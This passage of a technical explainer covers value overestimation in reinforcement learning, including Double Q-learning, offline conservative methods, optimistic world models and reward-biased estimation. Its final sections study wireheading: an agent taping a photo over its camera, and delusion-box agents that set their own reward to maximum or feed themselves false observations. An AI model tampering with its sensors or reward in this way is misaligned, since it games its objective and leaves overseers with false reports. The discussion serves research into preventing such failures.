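A target network can prevent some very large overestimates by preventing divergence. In Weissmann and colleagues' grid world, for example, Q-learning failed without a target network, and they blame early overestimation. But freezing the target does not reduce a bias that comes from the objective itself.

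Suppose a robot earns 1 point at every step forever. With γ = 0.9, the true value of its state is 10. Its loss is half the squared error against a frozen target, minus 0.1 × V, a small bonus for predicting a high value. Once the live network has fitted this objective, its estimate is

V = 1 + 0.9V⁻ + 0.1

where V⁻ is the copy's value. If both networks start at the correct value of 10, the live estimate rises to 10.1. The refresh passes this on to the target, the next estimate is 10.19, and the sequence approaches 11.

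Doubling the refresh period roughly halves the speed of this rise but does not change the end point of 11. If the target were the robot's actual return, the same bonus would cause an error of only 0.1. Bootstrapping makes the error ten times larger, even though the update is a semi-gradient with a target network, as the third condition requires.

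## Why can value estimates rise when no gradient passes through the target?

In the last example, a bonus for high values pushed the robot's estimate from 10 to 11. Q-learning can overestimate values even without such a bonus. Its target uses the estimated value of whichever next action looks best, and an action can look best because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high.

### The best of ten noisy estimates

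Suppose the robot can use ten grips, all truly worth 0. Its estimates have independent errors that follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is not. If Φ(x) is the probability that one error is below x, the probability that all ten are below x is Φ(x)¹⁰. This reaches one half at x = 1.50, so half the time the highest estimate is above 1.50. Its average is

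∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ is the density of the bell curve. The factor of 10 is there because any of the ten grips could come out on top, and Φ(x)⁹ is the chance that the other nine are lower.

Now let every grip lead back to the same choice, with no reward and a discount factor of 0.9. Each round of updates, or *backup*, replaces every estimate with its target plus a fresh error. If the estimates average m before a backup, the highest averages m + 1.54, and the new estimates average 0.9 times that. They stop rising when

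m = 0.9 (m + 1.5388)

m = 0.9 × 1.5388 / 0.1 ≈ 13.8

Every true value is still 0, and the rewards were correct. Taking the maximum pushes the estimates up, so a stop-gradient around the target would change nothing.

The example assumes that all ten grips are equally good, that their errors are independent and equally large, and that each backup draws new errors. A real learner takes smaller steps, which average out some of the noise, and a network's errors tend to persist and to affect several actions at once. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the expected maximum falls by half, to 0.77. But the bias doesn't require errors to be independent or normally distributed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* proves that if the errors on m equally good actions sum to zero and their average square is C, the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). For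 ten actions with C = 1, that is one third.

A learner that stores each value separately and gradually shrinks its step size eventually reaches the right values, but it can take a very long time. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) showed this with roulette. A simulated player could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away. Nearly every bet loses 5.3 cents on average, so the player should leave. After 100,000 updates of every action, with a discount factor of 0.95, Q-learning's estimates for the bets were still between $22.63 and $22.67.

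An early win on a long shot raises the highest estimate, which enters the target for all the other bets because every bet leads back to the same table. With step sizes of 1/n, the excess shrinks roughly as n^(−0.05) even without new errors, so it falls by less than half between the first update and the 100,000th. Step sizes that shrank more slowly brought the estimates down to about $9.60. Optimism that designers add for exploration should fade as the agent tries an action, but these bets were still overvalued after 100,000 tries.

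### Choosing with one estimate and valuing with another

Van Hasselt's remedy, *Double Q-learning*, keeps two tables of values, A and B. Each experience updates only one of them, picked at random. An update to A has three steps:

1. Find the next action with the highest value in A.
2. Look up that action's value in B.
3. Move A's estimate toward the reward plus the discounted value from B.

For an update to B, the tables swap roles. A will still choose a grip whose estimate in A is high by luck, but B's estimates come from other experiences, so B's error for that grip is zero on average. With ten equally good grips, the bias disappears.

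When the grips differ in value, the method can underestimate the best one. Suppose one grip is worth 1 and another 0, and each table has errors with a standard deviation of 1. Table A picks the worse grip 24% of the time, so the value from B averages 0.76, while the maximum of a single table would average 1.20. The 0.76 is accurate for the grips A picks, on average, but too low for the best grip. Van Hasselt proves that the double estimate is never too high on average, and is too low whenever the choosing table might pick an inferior action.

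Better decisions don't always come with more accurate values. In a small grid world with noisy rewards, Double Q-learning earned much more reward than Q-learning, yet after 10,000 steps its estimate of the starting position's value was hardly any closer to the true value.

Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver applied the idea to DQN in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. Their version, Double DQN, chooses the next action with the live network and values it with the target network. To measure overestimation, they compared the networks' average predictions with the discounted returns the trained agents received. DQN's predictions were too high in all 49 Atari games they tested, by widely varying amounts. In two games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores dropped as the predictions rose sharply.

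Double DQN's predictions were much closer to the real returns. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score rose from 93.5% to 114.7%. Only the target had changed, so the improvement is good evidence that overestimation had been hurting DQN. Overestimation isn't always harmful, though, since DQN played Pong perfectly while slightly overestimating its returns.

The Atari games in this test were deterministic, so random rewards can't explain the errors. Van Hasselt and his colleagues show another source of error with a small example. They fitted ten curves, one per action, to exact values at slightly different sets of points. All ten actions had the same true values, but the curves were wrong in different places, so the highest estimate at each point was almost always above the true value.

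A target network is a poor substitute for an independent table because it matches the live network just after each refresh, which briefly makes Double DQN the same as ordinary Q-learning. A tuned version of Double DQN therefore refreshes the target network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000.

Later measurements confirm that the copy isn't independent enough. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 Atari games. They trained two value functions that share hidden layers, each supplying values for the other's targets. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised the overall score by 31%. Completely separate networks reduced overestimation further and often underestimated, but they raised the score by only 23%. Training each separate network on its own data lowered the predictions again and substantially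 harmed play.

DQN still overestimates action values under modern training settings. Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026) found this in all 57 games in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*. They added a final layer that raises or lowers every action's value along with the average across actions. This layer reduced overestimation in every game and matched DQN's best overall score in under 40% of the training time.

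They say they can't fully explain the smaller bias, but suggest that spreading each correction over all the actions may restrain unusually high estimates. That fits the ten-grip example, where only differences between the errors matter, because an error that raises all ten values equally can't make one grip look better than the rest.

### Actions missing from the record

An agent that is still collecting data will eventually try an action it overvalues and correct its estimate from the result, but an agent learning from a fixed dataset never gets that result.

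Take a state where the record shows one action, which earns nothing and leads back to the same state. Nobody tried the other available action. The network has to guess its value, and suppose it always guesses 0.5 more than the value of the recorded action, Q. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target for the recorded action is then 0.9(Q + 0.5), and training settles at

Q = 0.9Q + 0.45 = 4.5

The untried action's estimated value ends up at 5, even though the recorded action earned nothing every time and the record contains no noise. More copies of the same data wouldn't correct this estimate. Double Q-learning wouldn't either if both networks gave the action the same estimate, because the network that evaluates the action would have the same error as the network that chose it.

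Fujimoto, Meger and Precup named this problem *extrapolation error* in 2019. In one experiment, they trained two agents on the same stream of data, produced by the actions of only one of them. The other agent did much worse, which they attributed to false values for actions it never got to test. Their remedy, BCQ, limits the agent to actions that resemble those in the data.

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020, instead corrects the values by adding a penalty that lowers those of unrecorded actions relative to recorded ones. *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) describes the result as a lower bound on the policy's true value. In the example, a penalty large enough to push the untried action's value below the recorded action's changes the equation to Q = 0.9Q, so the recorded action's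 value returns to 0.

The penalty would do the same if the untried action were the better one, because the two cases can't be distinguished from the recorded data. *Rainbow-DemoRL* (2026) reports that CQL tends to severely underestimate values. An agent that later starts collecting its own data must bring its values back to the right scale before it can learn effectively.

The best correction depends on the task. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares CQL with Implicit Q-Learning, the expectile method that never evaluates untried actions, and with TD3+BC, which rewards the policy for imitating the recorded actions. Implicit Q-Learning was the most dependable across environments. CQL generally matched it and did significantly better in two environments, while TD3+BC usually did worse. All three ran with default settings,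 so tuning might change the ranking.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse SLAM Throughput Control* (2026) shows why a high predicted value is weak evidence even after a conservative correction. It compares three methods with an existing controller, using five random seeds. Fitted Q evaluation estimates a policy's long-run value from recorded data by bootstrapping.

| Method | Change in estimated long-run value | Change in immediate reward |
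|---|---|---|
| CQL | +23.0% | −114.2% |
| BCQ | +10.5% | +0.6% |
| TD3+BC | +9.9% | −2.9% |

CQL has by far the highest estimated value and by far the lowest immediate reward, which ranged from −226% to +17% across seeds. A good policy can give up reward now to earn more later, so the table doesn't prove that CQL's estimate is wrong. But someone who picked the method with the highest estimate would be relying on the estimate that selection is most likely to have inflated.

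### Plans that suit the model's mistakes

A world model trained only on observed outcomes, with no reward gradient reaching it, can still give an optimistic forecast for the plan an agent picks. The agent compares many imagined plans and picks the one with the highest predicted return, which favours plans whose returns the model overestimates.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described this effect in business decisions. They showed that even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen option should turn out worse than its estimate on average. For equally good plans with independent bell-curve errors, the overestimate grows with the number of plans:

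| Plans compared | Average overestimate of the chosen plan, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

So a more thorough search inflates the forecast more, even though the model is the same. Real differences between the plans reduce this effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, they originally put the inflation at 0.22, but in 2007 they corrected a simulation error and raised it to 0.54. At three standard deviations apart, the corrected figure is 0.07.

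Favourable bias can therefore come from selection as well as from gradients. Blocking gradients into a system's beliefs stops reward from altering the forecasts, but the forecast for the chosen plan can still be biased. In Q-learning, the selected estimate also becomes a target, so the bias spreads into the trained values. A planner with a frozen model still acts on a forecast that is too high, but its belief parameters don't change.

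Improving the policy also takes it away from the data that made the model accurate. The theorem that Wei and colleagues restate has a second term for this, which is zero only when the agent behaves like the policy that gathered the data:

2√2 · γ · R_max / (1 − γ)² × √ε_π

ε_π limits how far the new policy's action probabilities can be from the old policy's. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and a small divergence of 0.01, this term alone allows an error of about 25, when the largest possible return is 10. The actual error may be far smaller, but the theorem's bound is now too loose to exclude any possible return.

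*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) examines when a model's errors can reverse the ranking of two policies, so that the model predicts more reward for one but the other earns more in the real world. If the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, such a pair exists for every model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the real one, except in degenerate cases where all policies are equally good. This holds even if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies.

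Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan without risking a large one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model's probability for any set of next states is off by at most δ. The model and the world can't disagree about two policies by more than 1 point each, in opposite directions, as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ

The left-hand side is roughly the number of steps the agent looks ahead. An error of one percentage point allows 11 steps, and an error a hundred times smaller allows 101. The limit is exact in the worst case. These results cover finite sets of states and actions. They show that bad pairs exist, but not that training will find them.

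### Imagined rewards in AntMaze

Khassanov (2026), in *When the World Model Lies*, looked for this failure in DreamerV3, which trains its world model without gradients from the actor. The task was AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze and gets almost no reward until it arrives. Khassanov compared the average reward in imagined play with the average in the replay buffer, over five seeds:

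| Steps in the environment | Imagined reward | Reward in replay |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 300,000 | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| 500,000 | 1.50 | 0.030 |

At the end, imagined reward was 50 times higher than recorded reward, and the agent's return in evaluation was still below 0.05. In the usual AntMaze, the reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. If Khassanov kept that scale, the average imagined reward per step was higher than any real step could give. In a version with frequent rewards, the gap between imagined and recorded reward stayed below 0.05, which suggests that regular feedback corrects the reward predictions.

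The table gives average rewards, so it doesn't show the total return the agent imagined. Replay also includes the behaviour of earlier, weaker policies, but the poor evaluation results make this unlikely to explain most of the gap. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of selection, since a reward predictor that was too high everywhere would produce the same numbers. Comparing predictions along the policy's own imagined paths with predictions along random ones would separate these two explanations.

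Khassanov also reports an early warning sign of the gap. The mismatch between the model's predicted and encoded states fell from 1.00 to 0.15 during training, about 50,000 steps before the gap opened, and the mismatch and the gap had a correlation of −0.91. But both moved steadily in one direction throughout training, and any two such trends will correlate strongly. Khassanov proposes three countermeasures and reports that combining them reduces the gap 14-fold, but that figure is a model's prediction, not a measured result.

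### Correcting the forecast for the chosen plan

Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting each estimate toward the value expected before seeing it. Suppose the true values of ten plans vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the model's errors are just as large. The best guess for a plan's true value is then half its estimate. The highest of the ten estimates averages 2.18, while the true value of that plan averages 1.09, so halving the estimate removes the bias. This works because the agent chooses using only the estimates, and each adjusted estimate is already the average true value given those estimates. If the prior expectations are wrong, the adjusted estimates can still be biased.

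Adjustment can also change which plan ranks highest. Suppose a well-tested plan has an estimate of 1.0 with an error standard deviation of 0.5, and a barely tested plan has an estimate of 1.5 with an error standard deviation of 2. With the same prior expectations, the adjusted values are 0.8 and 0.3, so the agent should take the well-tested plan.

Agents that plan from a fixed dataset often use a cruder form of this caution. Wei and colleagues note that designers usually freeze the model and then need other protection, such as a penalty for uncertain predictions. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* describes one such method, MOReL, which replaces highly uncertain transitions with dead ends so that a plan can't gain by passing through them. As with CQL, the agent may then avoid a good option only because the dataset contains little information about it.

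The idea behind Double Q-learning also applies to planning with learned models. An agent can choose a plan with one model and forecast its return with another, trained on separate data. If the two models' errors are independent, the forecast for the chosen plan is unbiased. But if neither model was trained on glass jars, both may overrate the same plan for gripping them. Trying the plan on real jars would reveal this, and the agent's choice doesn't bias the results because it chose the plan before seeing them.

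## Can a deliberate bias toward high reward be justified?

An agent that overrates a plan can correct its forecast by trying the plan, but if it underrates the plan, it stops trying it and stays too pessimistic, like the robot that gave up on glass jars. Some designers counteract this pessimism by deliberately biasing the agent's model toward high reward.

### Errors that survive

Suppose a robot can lift boxes with a clamp, which has a known success rate of 50%, or with a suction cup. The robot considers only two models of the suction cup, which predict success rates of 70% and 10%. Each success earns 1 point, and the penalty per attempt is the same for both tools, so it can be ignored. The robot picks a model by maximum likelihood, then uses the tool with the higher success rate under that model.

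Even if suction's true success rate is 70%, the first attempt can fail. A failure has probability 0.9 under the 10% model and 0.3 under the 70% model, so the robot picks the 10% model and switches to the clamp. It then gets no more data about suction and loses 0.2 points per attempt, even though its predictions about the clamp are all correct.

The opposite error doesn't last. If the true rate is 10% and the first attempt happens to succeed, the robot picks the 70% model and keeps using suction. After two failures, the 10% model fits better.

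Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, proved a general version for an agent that acts at every step on the most likely of finitely many models. The agent's estimate converges to a model that correctly predicts what happens under its own policy, which control engineers call *closed-loop identification*. The model may still be wrong about actions the policy doesn't take.

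Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, give a short proof that the remaining errors all point the same way. If m is the model the agent ends up with, then

best reward in m = policy's reward in m = policy's reward in the world ≤ best reward in the world

The first equality holds because the agent's policy is optimal for m, and the second because m is accurate about everything the policy does. The inequality holds because some other policy might do better in the world. For the robot stuck with the clamp, the four quantities are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. So the final model can't overstate the best available reward, though it may understate it.

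Not every problem has this trap. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) proved in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* that, with finitely many actions and candidate models, an agent that always takes the action that looks best can get stuck exactly when a *decoy* exists. A decoy is a false model that ranks an inferior action first and is right about that action's reward. The 10% model is a decoy because it ranks the clamp first and correctly gives it a 50% success rate. If the robot knew that the two success rates added up to 120%, it could work out the suction cup's 70% from the clamp's 50%, and there would be no decoy.

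When a decoy exists, an agent that starts with one trial of each action has a chance, possibly very small, of repeating the inferior action forever. Slivkins and colleagues found decoys in almost all instances of several common problem types, including those where reward is a linear function of the action. Agents with linear models can avoid getting stuck if their circumstances vary enough to make them try different actions.

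### Reward-biased maximum likelihood

Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, corrected the pessimism by adding a bias in the opposite direction. Their agent picks the model m that maximises

α(t) × J(m) + log-likelihood of the data under m

where J(m) is the highest long-run average reward any policy could earn if m were true, and t is the number of steps so far. It then acts as if m were true. The weight α(t) must grow without limit, but more slowly than t, so that α(t)/t goes to zero.

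The failed suction attempt shows why the weight must keep growing. That failure gives the 10% model an advantage of ln(0.9/0.3) = 1.10 in log-likelihood. The best reward is 0.7 under the 70% model and 0.5 under the 10% model, so the bonus favours the 70% model by 0.2α. The robot tries suction again once α exceeds 5.5. After two failures, α would have to exceed 11, so a fixed weight of 8 would make the robot try again after one early failure but not after two. Campi and Kumar (1998), in *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, explain that when there are finitely many models, bad luck can give a false one only a limited advantage. A weight that grows without limit eventually outweighs that advantage.

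The weight must also grow more slowly than the data, or the robot may never conclude that suction is bad. If the true rate is 10%, each suction attempt increases the 10% model's log-likelihood advantage by about 0.79 on average. The robot returns to suction whenever 0.2α exceeds the accumulated advantage.

| Weight α(t) | If suction works 70% of the time | If suction works 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
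| 8 | Can stay with the clamp forever | Soon stops using suction |
| √t | Always returns to suction | Uses suction in 0.25% of the first 10,000 attempts and 0.025% of the first million |
| t | Always returns to suction | Uses suction in about 25% of attempts forever |
| 6t | Always returns to suction | Uses suction every time |

The proof uses both requirements on α. Because α grows slowly, closed-loop identification still holds, so the model's best reward can't stay above the true best. It can't stay below the true best either, because α grows without limit. The two must therefore match, so Kumar and Becker's agent follows an optimal policy and earns the same long-run average reward as an agent that knew the dynamics from the start.

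This guarantee covers the agent's reward but not the accuracy of its whole model. Suppose the robot also has a magnet that works 20% of the time, but its model puts the rate at 30%. Correcting this error wouldn't change the best available reward, so the bonus gives the robot no reason to try the magnet.

A bias toward high reward leads to the true model in *linear–quadratic control*, an important class of problems in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus noise, and costs are quadratic. Levanony and Caines, in *Stochastic linear–quadratic adaptive control*, show that many false models can match the true system's behaviour under the agent's own policy. Among these models, the true one has the lowest optimal cost, so a bonus for low cost picks it out, even though the bonus makes the update self-serving.

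With a continuous range of models, the best-fitting false model can have an arbitrarily large likelihood advantage. Campi and Kumar still proved that the method works for linear–quadratic problems, provided the weight grows more slowly than log t and the true system lies outside a negligible set of exceptions. They also showed that the number of sizeable errors the estimate makes about the agent's own policy is at most about the size of the weight.

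### Comparison with upper-confidence methods

*Upper-confidence methods*, which Lai and Robbins introduced in 1985, are a better-known way to use optimism. For each action, they find the highest reward that is still plausible given the data, then take the action with the highest figure. To apply this to whole models, an agent considers those within a fixed distance of the best-fitting one and picks the one with the highest optimal reward. Reward-biased estimation replaces the fixed limit with a penalty that grows as a model's fit worsens. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes the two as the constrained and penalised forms of the same optimisation problem.

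The two methods also distribute optimism differently. Suppose an action has been tried N times, its average reward is p, and the noise follows a bell curve with variance 1. Reward-biased estimation maximises

αθ − N(θ − p)²/2

over the believed reward θ. The maximum is at θ = p + α/N, and dividing the objective's value there by α gives the action a score of p + α/(2N). An upper-confidence score has the form p + c/√N. An action tried 4 times therefore gets 25 times the bonus of one tried 100 times under the reward-biased method, but only 5 times the bonus under the upper-confidence method.

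For problems with linear rewards, Hung and colleagues proved that setting α = √t limits the total reward lost over T steps to roughly √T log T, the same rate as a standard upper-confidence method. In simulations, their method lost less reward than the upper-confidence method.

An upper-confidence method keeps the estimate p separate from the bonus, so a robot can use their sum to choose a tool and still report p to the staff. Reward-biased estimation builds the bonus into the belief. In a simple problem, the agent can easily calculate the unbiased estimate as well, but a neural network trained with the bonus has no unbiased copy unless someone trains a second model.

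Upper-confidence methods need good estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from large networks. Reward-biased estimation doesn't need these estimates, but finding the best model can also be hard. In *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning*, Mete, Singh and Kumar describe a procedure for problems with finitely many states and actions, but it isn't guaranteed to find the best model. They call efficient computation an important open problem.

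### A reward gradient in DreamerV3

*Optimistic World Models* applies the reward bias to deep networks by using gradients. In DreamerV3, the actor's objective cannot change the world model. Mete and colleagues open that route deliberately by adding this loss to the model's training:

−α Σ A × log p(next state) − η Σ H

The sums run over the steps of an imagined trajectory. A is the *advantage*, the amount by which the imagined return exceeds the critic's prediction, scaled by the usual spread of returns. If an imagined step goes better than the critic predicted, the loss raises the probability the model assigns to that next state. DreamerV3 trains its actor with the same formula, but uses the probability of an action instead of a next state. H is the entropy of the predicted next state, and including it with a small weight η discourages the model from becoming too certain.

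They set α to 0.0001 for every task. At 0.1, performance fell sharply on Cartpole Swingup Sparse, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and gets reward only when it succeeds. A weight of 0.03 on the entropy term was too high and prevented learning altogether.

Atari100K tests how well an agent plays 26 games after about two hours of practice on each. On the scale used earlier for Double DQN, where a human scores 100%, the optimistic version averaged 152.68% and ordinary DreamerV3 averaged 97.45%, over ten random seeds. But nearly all of the difference comes from two games:

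| | DreamerV3 | Optimistic DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Krull | 629% | 1,425% |
| Up N Down | 219% | 817% |
| Average of the other 24 games | 70.2% | 72.0% |
| Average of all 26 games | 97.5% | 152.7% |

Krull and Up N Down account for 97% of the gain. Scores rose in 14 games, fell in 11 and stayed at zero in Freeway. The improvement in Krull is doubtful because a few very high scores produced it. The mean raw score doubled from 8,320 to 16,816, while the median fell from 8,955 to 7,215. In Up N Down, the median more than tripled.

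Optimism should help most when rewards are rare, and several results fit this. On Acrobot Swingup Sparse, the average score rose from 8.4 to 34.6 when the agent received direct measurements, and from 14.2 to 38.6 when it received images. In Private Eye, an Atari game that demands long exploration, the average rose from 894 to 1,676, although the median stayed at 100. The entropy term also improved results on the cartpole task, so optimism alone can't explain the gain there. The experiments measured scores, not how far the model's forecasts departed from the truth.

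The convergence theorem doesn't cover this agent. Mete and colleagues divide the log-likelihood by t, so the theorem requires the weight to shrink to zero, but more slowly than 1/t. This agent's weight is a constant 0.0001, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.0001t in the original objective.

In the suction example, that weight would do little lasting harm. If suction worked 10% of the time, the robot would use it about once in 40,000 attempts. But if suction worked 70% of the time and failed on the first try, the robot would make about 55,000 attempts before trying it again. Mete and colleagues also tested weights that shrink over time, and they suggest adapting the weight to the agent's experience. They leave the convergence of their gradient method to future work.

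### Optimistic dynamics with an adjusted reward

A model can also be optimistic without making the agent overestimate its return. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, train the model and the policy on one objective. It never exceeds the logarithm of the policy's true expected return, whatever the model predicts. The dynamics that maximise it give each trajectory a probability proportional to

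true probability × return

They prove this formula for a tighter version of the bound.

Consider a single grasp that succeeds 30% of the time, with a return of 2 for success and 1 for failure. The true average return is 1.3. The optimistic model gives success a probability of 0.46, as return-weighted training did for the tins. To compensate, the method replaces the reward. For a single grasp, the adjusted reward is

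ln(return) + ln(true probability / model probability)

| | Success | Failure | Average in the optimistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.30 | 0.70 | |
| Model's probability | 0.46 | 0.54 | |
| Original return | 2 | 1 | 1.46 |
| Adjusted reward | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The adjusted figure, 0.26, is the logarithm of the true average, 1.3. The second term of the adjusted reward cancels the optimism by subtracting from the reward for outcomes that the model has made too likely. More exaggeration lowers the objective. If the model gave success a probability of 0.9, for example, the average adjusted reward would fall to −0.17.

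Using the original reward with the optimistic model can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the robot could instead pick up an item with a guaranteed return of 1.4. The optimistic model values the uncertain grasp at 1.46, although the grasp's true average return is 1.3, so the robot chooses the grasp. With the adjusted reward, the robot compares ln 1.3 with ln 1.4 and correctly takes the guaranteed item.

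Eysenbach and colleagues compared their method with the earlier VMBPO, which also trains an optimistic model but leaves out the logarithm of the reward. VMBPO favours policies with variable returns, for much the same reason that assuming success when planning led to overvaluing a lottery ticket. In a test with three states, one state gave slightly more reward than another, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. VMBPO chose the windy state and received less reward than the new method, which chose the calm one.

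In a small grid world where random noise pushed the agent off course, the new method learned faster than Q-learning with a perfect model. The new method's own model biased the noise toward the goal, and Eysenbach and colleagues think this helped the agent find the goal.

The adjusted reward depends on the true probabilities, which the agent doesn't know, so a classifier has to estimate the correction, as with the reweighting of imagined returns. The guarantee can fail if the classifier is wrong. For larger robot tasks, the researchers dropped the correction and trained the policy on the original reward, because the correction penalised the agent for visiting places where its model was wrong, which are often the places it most needs to explore.

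Without the correction, the method no longer guarantees against overestimation, but it roughly matched a standard model-based method on three walking and running tasks and did better on four manipulation tasks. On a drawer-opening task, its value estimates were more accurate than the standard method's. These tasks are deterministic, and when an action has only one possible outcome, the ideal optimistic model is the true one. Some optimism still appeared because the network was imperfect. In one task, the model predicted that a puck would slide toward the robot's gripper before the gripper touched it. The researchers credit the manipulation results mainly to a more accurate model, so those results are weak evidence that optimism itself helped.

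### When trying can correct the error

A bias toward high reward can help if it makes the agent try something useful, shrinks relative to the evidence, and concerns a belief that the attempt can disprove. Raising the magnet's forecast from 20% to 40% would make the forecast worse without changing the robot's choice, because it would still prefer suction at 70%. The bonus for metal tins made the robot try them, but the bonus's weight never shrank relative to the averaged evidence, so trying them didn't correct the forecast.

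A bias toward high reward is harder to justify when actions are irreversible. Suppose the clamp earns 0.5 points per step, for a total value of 5 with a discount factor of 0.9. A high-pressure suction cup would earn 0.7 per step, for a total of 7, but there is a 50% chance that its first use breaks the arm and ends all further reward. Its true value is therefore 3.5. A biased model that puts the risk at 10% values it at 6.3, so the robot tries it. If the arm breaks, the robot has strong evidence against its forecast but can no longer act on it. If many robots shared their data, one broken arm could protect the rest, so the same optimism might be acceptable for a fleet.

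The theorems for reward-biased estimation don't cover such losses. Hung and colleagues note that Kumar and Becker's convergence result assumes *irreducibility*, meaning the system can always get from any state to any other. A permanently broken arm violates this assumption. A guarantee about long-run average reward also doesn't limit the damage during learning, because a finite loss doesn't change an average over infinitely many steps.

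An agent trained on a fixed dataset can't try anything until someone deploys it. Suppose the dataset contains one failed suction attempt, and the two models were equally plausible beforehand. The 70% model now has a probability of 0.25, so suction succeeds 25% of the time on average, compared with 50% for the clamp. A robot that will keep learning over another 10,000 attempts loses 0.25 points on average by trying suction again, but it might discover an improvement worth 2,000 points. A robot that must commit to one tool based on the dataset gets no such benefit and should choose the clamp. Increasing α during training would eventually make it choose suction anyway, because the dataset would gain no new failures to offset the bonus.

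When agents learn from a fixed dataset, designers often penalize uncertain predictions, which reverses the bias. Eysenbach and colleagues report that earlier researchers found penalties for model error critical in this setting, but that a similar penalty lowered the performance of their own agents, which could collect new data.

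## Can an agent with grounded training still act to distort its beliefs?

Trying an action corrects a false forecast only if the agent's sensors record what happened, but an agent that chooses its own actions can often change what its sensors record.

Suppose the warehouse robot drops tins into a box, and a camera above the box counts them. Designers train the robot's world model on recorded footage with a proper scoring rule, and no reward gradient reaches the model. A separate planner then looks for the actions with the highest predicted count. The model learns that taping a photograph of a full box over the lens makes the camera count ten tins. This belief is true, and it leads the planner to tape the photograph over the lens.

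The training update determines how the model responds to data, but the agent's plan can change which data arrive. For a tin with a 30% success rate, even a forecast of exactly 30% has an average Brier loss of 0.21. With the tape over the lens, the model predicts a full box and the camera reports one, so the loss is zero. Later targets then depend on the belief parameters, because different parameters might have led to a plan that left the lens uncovered. A stop-gradient around the camera's count does not remove this dependence, because the parameters affect the count through the robot's arm.

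### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) made this problem precise with a device they call the *delusion box*, which sits between the environment and the agent's inputs. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a small program that the box applies to the next observation. At first the program leaves observations unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other. Ring and Orseau asked what four idealised agents would do with the box.

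A reinforcement-learning agent uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1, and can leave its other observations unchanged. If honest work earns an average reward of r̄, the agent does this by the time its probability that the box exists passes 1/(2 − r̄), which is two thirds for r̄ = 0.5. A goal-seeking agent feeds itself the observations that count as reaching its goal.

The third agent gets a point for each observation it predicts correctly. It programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, predicts that sequence without error, and receives no further information about the world. This is an extreme form of predictability bias. As with the tidied bin, ordinary supervised training wouldn't produce this behaviour by itself.

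Only the fourth agent avoids relying on the box. It seeks observations that rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and observations it wrote itself reveal nothing about the environment behind the box. But few designers want a machine whose only aim is to learn. Ring and Orseau argue for these results but don't fully prove them, and they assume agents with unlimited computing power.

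### Rewarding what the model believes

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) proposed computing an agent's utility from its model of the world instead of its observations. The agent infers a model from its history of actions and observations. It then works out how likely each hidden state is and averages the utilities of those states, weighted by likelihood.

In one of Hibbard's examples, the agent can directly observe a switch that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new random value. The agent earns 1 whenever its previous action matches the switch's current value. If it watches the switch, it can predict three steps out of four and guess the other, which earns 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875 on average. If it overwrites its observations, it loses track of the switch and earns 0.5. An agent that earned utility for matching its *observation* would reach the opposite conclusion:

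| Utility depends on | Watching the switch | Overwriting observations |
|---|---|---|
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |
| The switch, according to the model | 0.875 | 0.5 |

An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect to move its beliefs in a direction of its choosing, even if it is rewarded for what it believes. Say a robot's reward is the probability it assigns to a tin being in the box, currently 0.6. Looking will raise that probability to 1 with probability 0.6 and lower it to 0 with probability 0.4, so the expected reward is still 0.6. Taping up a photograph of the tin also leaves it at 0.6, because the robot's model accounts for the tape. The robot can raise the expected reward only by doing something that makes the tin more likely to be in the box.

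*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states more generally that an agent has no incentive to delude itself if its utility function depends only on the part of the world's state that self-delusion does not change. The paper adds that Hibbard regards his own functions as different in spirit.

Hibbard's demonstration consists of two examples, and he notes several limits. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model gains nothing from further observation, so it has no reason to keep its sensors accurate. The designer must also describe the goal before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in that model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the approach needs an accurate model, but points out that an inaccurate one causes simpler and more urgent problems than self-delusion,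 such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

### Which model judges the plan?

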